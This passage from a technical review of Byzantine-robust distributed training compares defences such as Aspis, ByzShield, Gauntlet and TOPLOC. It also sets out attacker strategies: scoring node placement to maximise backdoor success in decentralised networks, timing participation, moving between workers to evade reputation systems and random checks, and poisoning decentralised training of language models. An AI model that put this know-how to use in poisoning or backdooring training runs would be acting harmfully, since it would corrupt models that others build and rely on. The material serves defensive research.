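Konstantinidis and colleagues go further with Aspis, a method that creates a separate part for every possible trio of workers. With 15 workers, there are 455 parts, and each worker computes 91 of them. The workers are again interchangeable, because every set of q workers is in the same position.

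Aspis also compares pairs of workers. Any two honest workers agree on everything they both compute, so at least m − q workers are in complete agreement. If one group in complete agreement is larger than every other, the server ignores the workers outside it for that round.

Konstantinidis and colleagues consider three adversaries of varying strength:

- **Independent workers** falsify everything they compute without coordinating. Aspis detects all of them, so the only parts it loses are those for which all three copies came from Byzantine workers. With four Byzantine workers, that is 4 parts in 455.
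- **An omniscient adversary** knows the assignment and the detection method, and may pick new workers in every round. Its best plan is to have all q Byzantine workers disagree with the same q honest workers and agree with everyone else. This creates two equally large groups in complete agreement. The server cannot tell which one is honest, so it falls back on majority votes and a median. Four Byzantine workers can then corrupt 28 parts, or about 6%.
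- **A random adversary** controls a random set of workers and picks a new one every 50 rounds. These workers lie only where they can win the vote. A variant called Aspis+ shuffles the assignment in every round and remembers disagreements for up to 15 rounds. It caught all the Byzantine workers within about five rounds.

The next table shows the largest share of gradients that an adversary can corrupt by choosing which workers to compromise. There are 15 workers, and the three methods with redundancy use three copies of each gradient.

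| Byzantine workers | No redundancy | DETOX | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

With six or more Byzantine workers, even ByzShield is worse than no redundancy.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained an image classifier with 25 workers and five copies of each gradient. In every test they picked the Byzantine workers that could corrupt the most gradients. They report that ByzShield was at least 20% more accurate on average than DETOX or a plain coordinate-wise median when three or five Byzantine workers sent the small, consistent shifts used in the *A Little Is Enough* attack.

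With nine Byzantine workers reversing their gradients, the adversary won 60% of the votes under DETOX, and accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. Under ByzShield, the adversary won 36% of the votes, but accuracy was still fairly high. MultiKrum, which uses no redundancy, did better than ByzShield in this test. One training run took 10.8 hours with ByzShield, compared with 4 hours with DETOX and 3.1 with the plain median.

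Konstantinidis and colleagues used 15 workers and three copies. When the omniscient adversary controlled two or four workers and sent the same small shifts, Aspis was at least 35% ahead of DETOX and the plain median. When the attackers reversed their gradients, most methods reached about 80% accuracy, but DETOX failed against four well-chosen attackers. When the attackers were chosen at random and sent small shifts, Aspis+ led by at least 15%.

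Aspis took up to five times as long to train as other methods. It also needs large batches, because it splits each batch into 455 parts, and large batches can make a model less accurate. Partly for this reason, Konstantinidis and colleagues developed Aspis+, which needs only 35 parts for 15 workers.

### Does the adversary need to keep moving?

ByzShield lets the adversary choose new workers in every round, but its task assignment stays the same. The best workers to control in round 1 are therefore still the best in round 100, so the adversary gains nothing by switching.

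If the assignment is shuffled every round, two Byzantine workers that share a part with one honest worker in one round will probably share one with a different honest worker in the next. If the adversary has to keep the same workers, they soon disagree with too many honest workers and are exposed. But an adversary that knows each new assignment and can switch workers in time can control the best-placed workers in every round. Shuffling is therefore a good defence against a fixed compromised set, but it also increases the benefit of switching workers.

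Redundancy also requires a server that can give the same data to several workers. Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that their methods don't apply to federated learning, where the data stays on phones or within hospitals.

### Training without a server

In decentralised training, every worker has its own copy of the model. In each round, it trains this copy on its own data, then averages it with its neighbours' copies in a network. A false message reaches the sender's neighbours at once but takes longer to reach everyone else.

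*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) argues that the threat model should include an adversary's position in the network. Position doesn't matter when training uses a server, because a false message that gets past the server reaches all workers in the same round. For training without a server, researchers have often tested defences against attackers in random or arbitrary positions, which may make the defences look stronger than they are.

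Their score predicts how much a set of Byzantine workers will influence the others, without training any models. It starts from the weights that workers use for averaging. If kᵢ is the number of neighbours that worker i has, then two neighbours i and j give each other's models a weight of

wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + max(kᵢ, kⱼ))

Each worker gives the remaining weight to its own model. Let W be the matrix of all these weights. Entry (i, j) of Wᵗ shows how much of a change sent by worker j reaches worker i's model after t rounds of averaging. Suppose every Byzantine worker adds the same false vector to its model in every round. The score adds up the resulting influence over T rounds and averages it over the honest workers:

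Φ = (1/|H|) · Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ

Here t runs from 1 to T, i runs over the set H of honest workers, and j runs over the Byzantine workers.

Take five workers in a line, numbered 1 to 5, and two rounds. Every pair of neighbours gives each other a weight of 1/3. The workers at the ends keep a weight of 2/3 for their own models, and the others keep 1/3. If the adversary controls workers 2 and 4, their combined influence on the honest workers is:

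| | Worker 1 | Worker 3 | Worker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of averaging (W) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After two rounds of averaging (W²) | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 |

These entries sum to 22/9, so the average over three honest workers is 22/27, or about 0.81. Workers 2 and 3 would score only 0.52, and workers 1 and 2 only 0.26. The adversary has to evaluate the pair as a whole, because workers 2, 3 and 4 each score 0.33 on their own.

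The position of the Byzantine workers matters most in short runs. Over time, averaging spreads every message evenly and the entries of Wᵗ approach 1/m, so each further round adds the same amount to the score wherever those workers are.

### Results on six kinds of network

A network of 50 workers has about 2.1 million possible sets of five. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore add workers one at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most, and then try replacing individual workers. They tested the chosen sets on handwritten digits over 30 rounds, with 5 of 50 workers Byzantine.

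In one attack, the Byzantine workers added a fixed false vector to their models. In the other, they planted a backdoor by adding a small white square to a fifth of their training images and labelling those images as 0. The backdoor succeeds when an honest worker's model classifies an image of another digit with the white square as a 0. The table gives the accuracy lost to the first attack in percentage points and the success rate of the second.

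| Network | Accuracy lost: random workers | Accuracy lost: most neighbours | Accuracy lost: best score | Backdoor: random workers | Backdoor: best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tight groups joined in a ring | 18.2 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 39% | 44% |
| Ten tight groups, each linked to four others | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 41% | 45% |
| A few workers with very many neighbours | 14.1 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 20% | 60% |
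| Five loosely linked communities | 16.1 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 27% | 65% |
| A dense core and a sparse edge | 13.1 | 19.3 | 20.8 | 17% | 61% |
| Links only between nearby workers | 15.2 | 15.3 | 20.6 | 32% | 49% |

Compromising random workers does nearly as much harm as compromising well-chosen ones when all positions are similar, as in the first two networks. In a network with a core, choosing well more than triples the backdoor's success.

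Simpler rules also work on some networks. Picking the workers with the most neighbours is effective when a few workers are very well connected, but barely better than chance when links depend on distance. An earlier rule by Piaseczny and colleagues, which favours workers far from one another, did well on the two networks of tight groups and less well on those with hubs or a core. The score's lead over the best simple rule was often smaller than the uncertainty from using only five random seeds. But the score worked on all six networks, so an adversary using it doesn't need to know which simple rule suits which network.

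The score assumes that honest workers take plain averages. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested whether it still helps attackers against BALANCE, a 2024 robust aggregation rule in which a worker accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the worker's own. They used networks from BALANCE's original evaluation, with 4 of 20 workers Byzantine. Moving the attackers from their original positions to those chosen by the score raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring. In some cases BALANCE did worse against the backdoor than plain averaging.

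### What moving could add without a server

Gabrielli and Tolomei's adversary chooses its workers once, before training starts, and the network never changes. They don't study an adversary that moves.

Such an adversary would have an advantage that it lacks against a server, because a worker it releases still has a corrupted model, much like the cured processes in research on mobile agreement. If the adversary can control only one worker at a time in the line of five, its best score from staying in one place for two rounds is 0.33. By the same arithmetic, it scores 0.42 if it starts with worker 1 and then moves to worker 4, because worker 1 keeps much of the false vector in its model and passes some of it on to worker 2.

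### When only some workers take part

A server that contacts only a few workers in each round may happen to pick mostly Byzantine ones. Suppose k workers take part and the server draws them at random from a large population in which a share δ is Byzantine. The chance that at least half of the participants are Byzantine is approximately

P = Σᵢ C(k, i) · δⁱ · (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

where i runs from k/2, rounded up, to k, and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i participants out of k. For a small population, Maric and Abbas give an exact formula that accounts for the server not picking the same worker twice.

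With δ = 0.1 and k = 10, P is about 0.16%. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such round in T is

1 − (1 − P)ᵀ

which is about 80% for 1,000 rounds. More participants reduce the risk very quickly:

| Participants per round | δ = 0.1, one round | δ = 0.1, 1,000 rounds | δ = 0.2, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.0007% | 0.7% | 93% |
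| 50 | About one in a trillion | Almost 0 | 0.2% |

According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, training across phones typically uses at least 50 devices per round. Attackers are unlikely to form a majority of that many randomly chosen devices unless they are common. The danger is greater in small networks with poor connections, such as the satellite systems that Maric and Abbas have in mind. Satellites come into view in regular patterns, so rounds in these systems may not be independent. If they aren't, the formula for 1,000 rounds does not apply.

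A model can sometimes recover from a round in which most workers are Byzantine. In a simple convex problem, for example, later honest rounds can repair much of the damage. But robust aggregation rules guarantee nothing when most workers are Byzantine, and an adversary that recognises such a round can send whatever does the most harm.

Maric and Abbas simulated 200 workers, 15% of them Byzantine, with the coordinate-wise median. The squared error fell below 0.001 when 30% of the workers took part in each round, but stayed around 0.01 when only 3% did. Skipping rounds with fewer than eight participants removed the sudden increases in error but slowed training. Saving up messages until at least eight had arrived avoided most of the delay. Even with exactly eight participants, though, about one round in 50 would be at least half Byzantine, by the formula above.

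### How many participants are enough?

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many participants the server needs to stay safe for a whole run. Let a be the share of Byzantine participants that the aggregation rule is set to tolerate, which must be more than δ and less than 1/2. The chance that a random sample exceeds this share is at most e^(−kD), where

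D = a · ln(a/δ) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − δ))

Adding up this risk over T rounds gives at most T · e^(−kD). To keep the total risk below ε, it is therefore enough to have

k ≥ ln(T/ε)/D

If 10% of all workers are Byzantine (δ = 0.1), 25 participants are enough for 1,000 rounds at a 1% risk, provided the rule tolerates 12 Byzantine participants. The number grows with the logarithm of T, so 10,000 rounds would require 31 participants. But if 30% of all workers are Byzantine, 1,000 rounds require 137 participants.

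The server has to set its rule for the worst expected round, which makes the rule less accurate in all the others. An average round with 25 participants has only two or three Byzantine ones, but the rule must allow for 12. Allouah and colleagues show that the lasting error grows with the share the rule has to tolerate. Increasing the number of participants from 25 to 100 lowers that share from 48% to 27%. They also find that adding more participants eventually brings little improvement.

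### Choosing the right moment

These calculations assume that Byzantine workers take part as often as honest ones. If they take part with probability p_B and honest workers with probability p_H, the expected share of Byzantine participants is roughly

δp_B/(δp_B + (1 − δ)p_H)

With δ = 0.1, attackers that take part three times as often as honest workers make up 25% of an average round. In a round with ten participants, the chance that at least half are Byzantine then rises from 0.16% to about 8%. Attackers can raise this chance further by waiting for rounds with few honest participants. Unequal rounds in other methods, such as DynaBRO's rare rounds with large batches, create similar opportunities.

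An adversary that can move can simply wait until the server has chosen the participants and then compromise those. Su and Xu's adversary could predict the choice, because it knows the server's random bits. With 100 workers and ten participants per round, the adversary needs to control only five workers at a time to make up half the participants in every round. Random sampling then offers no protection, and q must stay below half the number of participants rather than half the number of workers.

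### Defences for partial participation

*Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) adapts Su and Xu's filter to workers that hold different kinds of data. In 2021, Data and Diggavi published a method in which only some workers take part in each round. According to *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023), the method requires at least three times as many participants in each round as there are Byzantine workers in total.

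Malinovsky and colleagues call this assumption restrictive. If 10% of a million phones were Byzantine, 300,000 phones would have to take part in every round. But the same condition would limit an adversary that picks its workers after seeing who will take part. If it can control 10 workers at a time and 30 take part, it controls at most a third of them.

Malinovsky and colleagues themselves allow rounds in which every participant is Byzantine, and limit what such a round can do. In most rounds, participants report only how much their gradient has changed since the previous model. The server shortens any reported change whose length exceeds

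λ = α · ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖

where α is a constant that the server chooses. It then combines the changes with a robust aggregation rule and adds the result to its previous estimate of the gradient.

If the loss is smooth, a small step can change an honest gradient only slightly, so the server can choose α large enough to leave honest messages intact. If the model has just moved by 0.01 and α = 2, the server limits each reported change to a length of 0.02, whatever the participants send. The possible damage shrinks as training settles and the steps get smaller.

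Small errors could still build up in the server's estimate, so in each round, with a small probability p, the server asks a larger sample of workers for complete gradients, which replace the old estimate. Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the method can converge even if the server contacts only one worker in the other rounds.

Allouah and colleagues object that the method depends on these occasional rounds, which in its analysis involve all the workers. They put its lasting error at the order of ζ²/p, where ζ² measures how much the workers' data differ. To limit computation, p has to be of order 1/n, so with 100 data points per worker the error could be about 100 times ζ². Malinovsky and colleagues define ζ² by the gradients on each worker's own finite dataset, and these differ by chance even if all data come from the same distribution, as Su and Xu assume. In that case, ζ² would be zero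 if the gradients were averages over the whole population. Malinovsky and colleagues also assume that the set of compromised workers is fixed.

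## How realistic is an adversary that moves between workers?

Whether a server should trust a worker's record depends on how attackers gain and lose control of machines in practice. Researchers disagree about this and had little evidence until recently. Several groups have now trained language models with contributors they didn't vet, and operators of large computing clusters have reported how often their hardware makes silent errors.

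### The dispute

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the set of compromised workers is fixed, arguing that registering participants in advance prevents impersonation. Some projects do control who takes part. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that only approved participants could help train INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, two earlier language models trained over the internet.

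But registration doesn't stop an attacker from breaking into a registered machine. Accounts can also change hands without a break-in. Lidin and colleagues note that the blockchain-registered identities used in Covenant-72B can change owners over time.

Dorfman and colleagues give several reasons to expect the set of compromised workers to change during training. Workers join and leave, software updates can open or close security holes, and attackers may switch workers to avoid detection. In volunteer computing, where people lend their own machines, hardware and network problems also cause intermittent failures. Dorfman and colleagues offer no field data for these reasons, some of which support a changing set better than others.

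An analyst can model workers that join and leave, or that fail intermittently, with a fixed Byzantine set by counting them as Byzantine for the whole run. This stops working only when the total number of workers that are Byzantine at some point in the run is too large.

Software updates could cause an adversary to move between workers, but probably not in the way Su and Xu assume. A security hole usually affects every device with the same version of the software, so an attacker might gain many devices at once and lose them all after the next update. The number of compromised workers would then rise and fall sharply, whereas in Su and Xu's model it never exceeds q.

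Moving between workers helps an attacker avoid detection only if the server keeps records. An attacker who controls ten machines and can take over ten more would normally do more harm by keeping all twenty. Moving helps if the old machines are no longer useful, for example because the server has excluded them, or if the attacker can't run more than ten at once.

Most federated learning software gives attackers no such reason to move. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 platforms and simulators, 11 of which have no defence against poisoning. The only defences it names for the other three are Krum and Bulyan, which are both memoryless.

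### How many phones could an attacker control?

Su and Xu let the adversary control a constant share of the workers, up to a quarter. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that controlling such a large share is unrealistic when the workers are phones. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 per device, buying them would cost more than $6 billion.

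An attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or compromise a popular app. It would still have to evade security scans and keep its code compatible with software that changes often. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the same access would let it steal passwords or commit bank fraud. They add that an insider who could reach a tenth or more of the phones would probably also control the server, which the usual threat model assumes is honest.

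They therefore put the practical limit at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who only poisons data and 0.01% for one who sends false messages. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at $25 each.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks at these limits against plain averaging. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent:

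| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | False messages from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. This seems too generous when attackers send false messages, because elsewhere they call a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. When the server limited the length of each message or used a robust aggregation rule, attacks from 1% of devices reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings.

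Random selection protects the server when only a small fraction of phones is compromised. If 0.01% of phones are compromised and the server selects 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised phone. An adversary that could move after the selection would need to control only 26 phones at a time to have a majority in every round. But it would have to be able to break into almost any phone within minutes, which is much harder than slowly acquiring 100,000 of them.

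When hospitals or banks train a model together, by contrast, there are at most about 100 participants and all of them take part in every round, so one compromised hospital among ten makes up 10% of the participants each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false messages unlikely here because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software, but a contract does not restrain an outside intruder.

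Chen, Zhao and colleagues have since tested existing attacks under more realistic conditions. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious, and clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. The server selected 10 of 100 clients at random in each round and used plain averaging. Attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several that had looked consistently strong lost their effect or visibly damaged the model.

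Some of the paper's calculations make attacks look harder than they are. The paper says an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. The exact number is 69, and an attacker with only ten clients would still get four or more into about one round in 120. The paper also puts the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, which is correct for a single client. With ten clients, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

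### What can an attacker see?

Su and Xu's adversary knows all the data and every honest message. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to read the data on every phone. They add that phones make predictions with a separate model from the one being trained, so an attacker can't study the model in training without breaking into a selected device.

Timing is another obstacle. Chen, Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker who waits for the honest messages before preparing a false one may miss the server's deadline, so they let malicious clients see only one another's updates. *XFED* (2026) questions whether attackers would even coordinate in every round, and studies compromised clients that prepare false messages independently.

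Much less is secret in training runs that anyone can join. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which each participant put its message in online storage that all the others could read, so an attacker could see some honest messages before sending its own. Participants also had access to the training text and the standard training program, so two parts of the full-knowledge assumption were nearly true.

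### Training that anyone can join

That project trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone with an internet connection could contribute without approval or identification, and the system paid contributors in cryptocurrency tokens according to how useful their messages were. It evaluated them with a method called Gauntlet:

1. A validator applies a participant's message to a copy of the model and measures how much the loss falls on a random sample of data.
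2. It repeats the test on data assigned to that participant. Someone who really trained on the assigned data should reduce the loss more there than on the random sample.
3. It checks that the message arrived on time and in the right format, and that the participant's copy of the model is up to date.
4. It combines the results into a score that depends partly on earlier rounds. The 15 participants with the highest scores contribute to the next update.

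Steps 1 and 2 take a lot of computation, so the validators could compare only five participants per round. At least ten of the 15 contributions therefore entered each update without a loss test in that round. The system scaled all contributions to the same length before adding them so that no single large one could dominate.

Lidin and colleagues were particularly concerned about participants trying to earn tokens without doing the work. A participant could copy someone else's message before the deadline, or register several times and send the same message from each account. The assigned data help expose both tricks. The payment formula also discourages multiple accounts by squaring each participant's score relative to the lowest, so one strong participant earns more than several weak ones. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their checks might miss some malicious behaviour, and that a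 bad message could do harm before the sender's score fell.

*Covenant-72B* used an updated version of Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The model was broadly comparable to Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional datacentre. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described it as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

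At least 70 different identities contributed to Covenant-72B. On average, 24.4 participants sent messages in each round, and the system used messages from 16.9 of them. The rest were not necessarily attackers, because the system used at most 20 messages per round and rejected some for poor quality or failed checks as well as for apparent bad faith. The report's example of bad faith is suspected copying, which is much milder than the attacks in the proofs because a copied message can still improve the model.

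A constant share of attackers is more plausible here than among phones. With about 17 contributors per round, two attackers would make up 12% and nine would be a majority. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so nine attackers would need at least 72. That would be expensive, but it would cost far less than controlling millions of phones.

The set of participants changed slowly. Training ran for more than 110,000 steps at 30 steps per round, or more than 3,600 rounds. If 20 identities were present at the start, the other 50 arrived at a rate of at most about one every 70 rounds. These figures don't include accounts that changed owners, and they measure ordinary turnover, not attacks. Still, this turnover is much slower than a new group of workers every round, which for Covenant-72B would mean every 21 minutes.

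Moving between workers could help an attacker against Gauntlet even if the moves are slow, because a highly rated account keeps its rating for a while after the attacker buys or breaks into it. If the system then drops the account, the attacker can move to another.

### Checking the work instead of the worker

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) gave untrusted contributors a more limited role. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, having it attempt maths and programming problems and learn from the attempts that succeeded. Contributors generated the attempts, while trusted machines computed the gradients and updated the model. A dishonest contributor could therefore send bad training examples but not an arbitrary gradient.

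Contributors also had to prove they had used the right model. A method called TOPLOC records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens as it writes an answer. A trusted validator can recompute these values from the finished text up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated the text. Other checks detect contributors that stop answers early to save money, use a smaller model to write the text, or choose easy problems. If an answer file fails, the system rejects the file, fines the contributor and removes the contributor from the run.

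Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, later used a new version of TOPLOC in an open project to generate training data. More than 1,250 processors joined the project in three days.

These checks don't depend on a contributor's history, so a moving attacker can't exploit a good record. But the validators save time by checking only a random part of the work. Suppose they check 10% of files and recognise every false file they check. An attacker would then get nine false files accepted, on average, before losing a machine. If it could use ten machines, it would get about 90 accepted, even if it never controlled more than one at a time.

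Random checks also depend on secrecy. Contributors don't know which files the validators will check, so they have a reason to be honest every time. Su and Xu's adversary knows the server's random bits, so it would falsify only files that nobody was going to check.

Workers can also compute correctly but supply corrupted training data. *Hail to the Thief*, by Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, showed experimentally that malicious participants can poison this kind of decentralised reinforcement learning.

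### Faults that move without an attacker

Hardware can also make a worker send false messages. In silent data corruption, a processor produces a wrong result without an error signal. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek have drawn attention to the problem.

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two for Gemini. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that it caused 1.4% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions. These rates probably miss some errors, because silent corruption doesn't always stop a run. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a survey of Meta's machines that found about one in 1,000 was affected.

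Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and a healthy one. Their software made healthy machines produce exactly the same results, so any difference came from the hardware.

Some of the faulty machines were healthy at first and began to fail only after they had been used in training. The provider was repairing the faulty machines to return them to service. Machines can therefore join or leave the faulty set without an adversary. Individual machines also failed inconsistently. One made no errors in the first 450 steps of a test. Another rarely made errors under close monitoring, which reduced its workload, but made them at every step under lighter monitoring.

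Most errors were small. In the worst case, the gradient was off by 5.1% of its length. If one worker in 1,000 had an error of that size, a plain average would be off by about 0.005%. But small errors don't guarantee a good model. Ma and colleagues also adapted an existing language model to answer multiple-choice questions, and the loss jumped on three faulty machines. Two of the models recovered. The third model's loss jumped near the end of training, and it finished with every question wrong, while the model from the healthy machine got 91% right.

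These faults move between machines, but a fixed compromised set can still include every machine affected. Llama 3 used 16,384 processors, or 2,048 machines if each held eight. Even if a different machine caused each of the six interruptions, only about 0.3% of the machines were ever faulty during those 54 days. If operators had noticed only one faulty machine in ten, the total would be about 3%. An analyst could count all of these machines as Byzantine from the start, and the honest machines would still be a large majority.

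Ma and colleagues found that a standard technique based on checksums didn't detect the errors reliably. They suggest adding a spare worker that repeats another worker's calculation in each step and compares the results. With 1,000 workers, the spare would check each one about once every 1,000 steps. It should eventually find a machine that often makes errors, but it could miss a short burst of errors. Su and Xu's adversary could avoid detection altogether, because it would know which worker would be checked next and could let that worker send an honest gradient.
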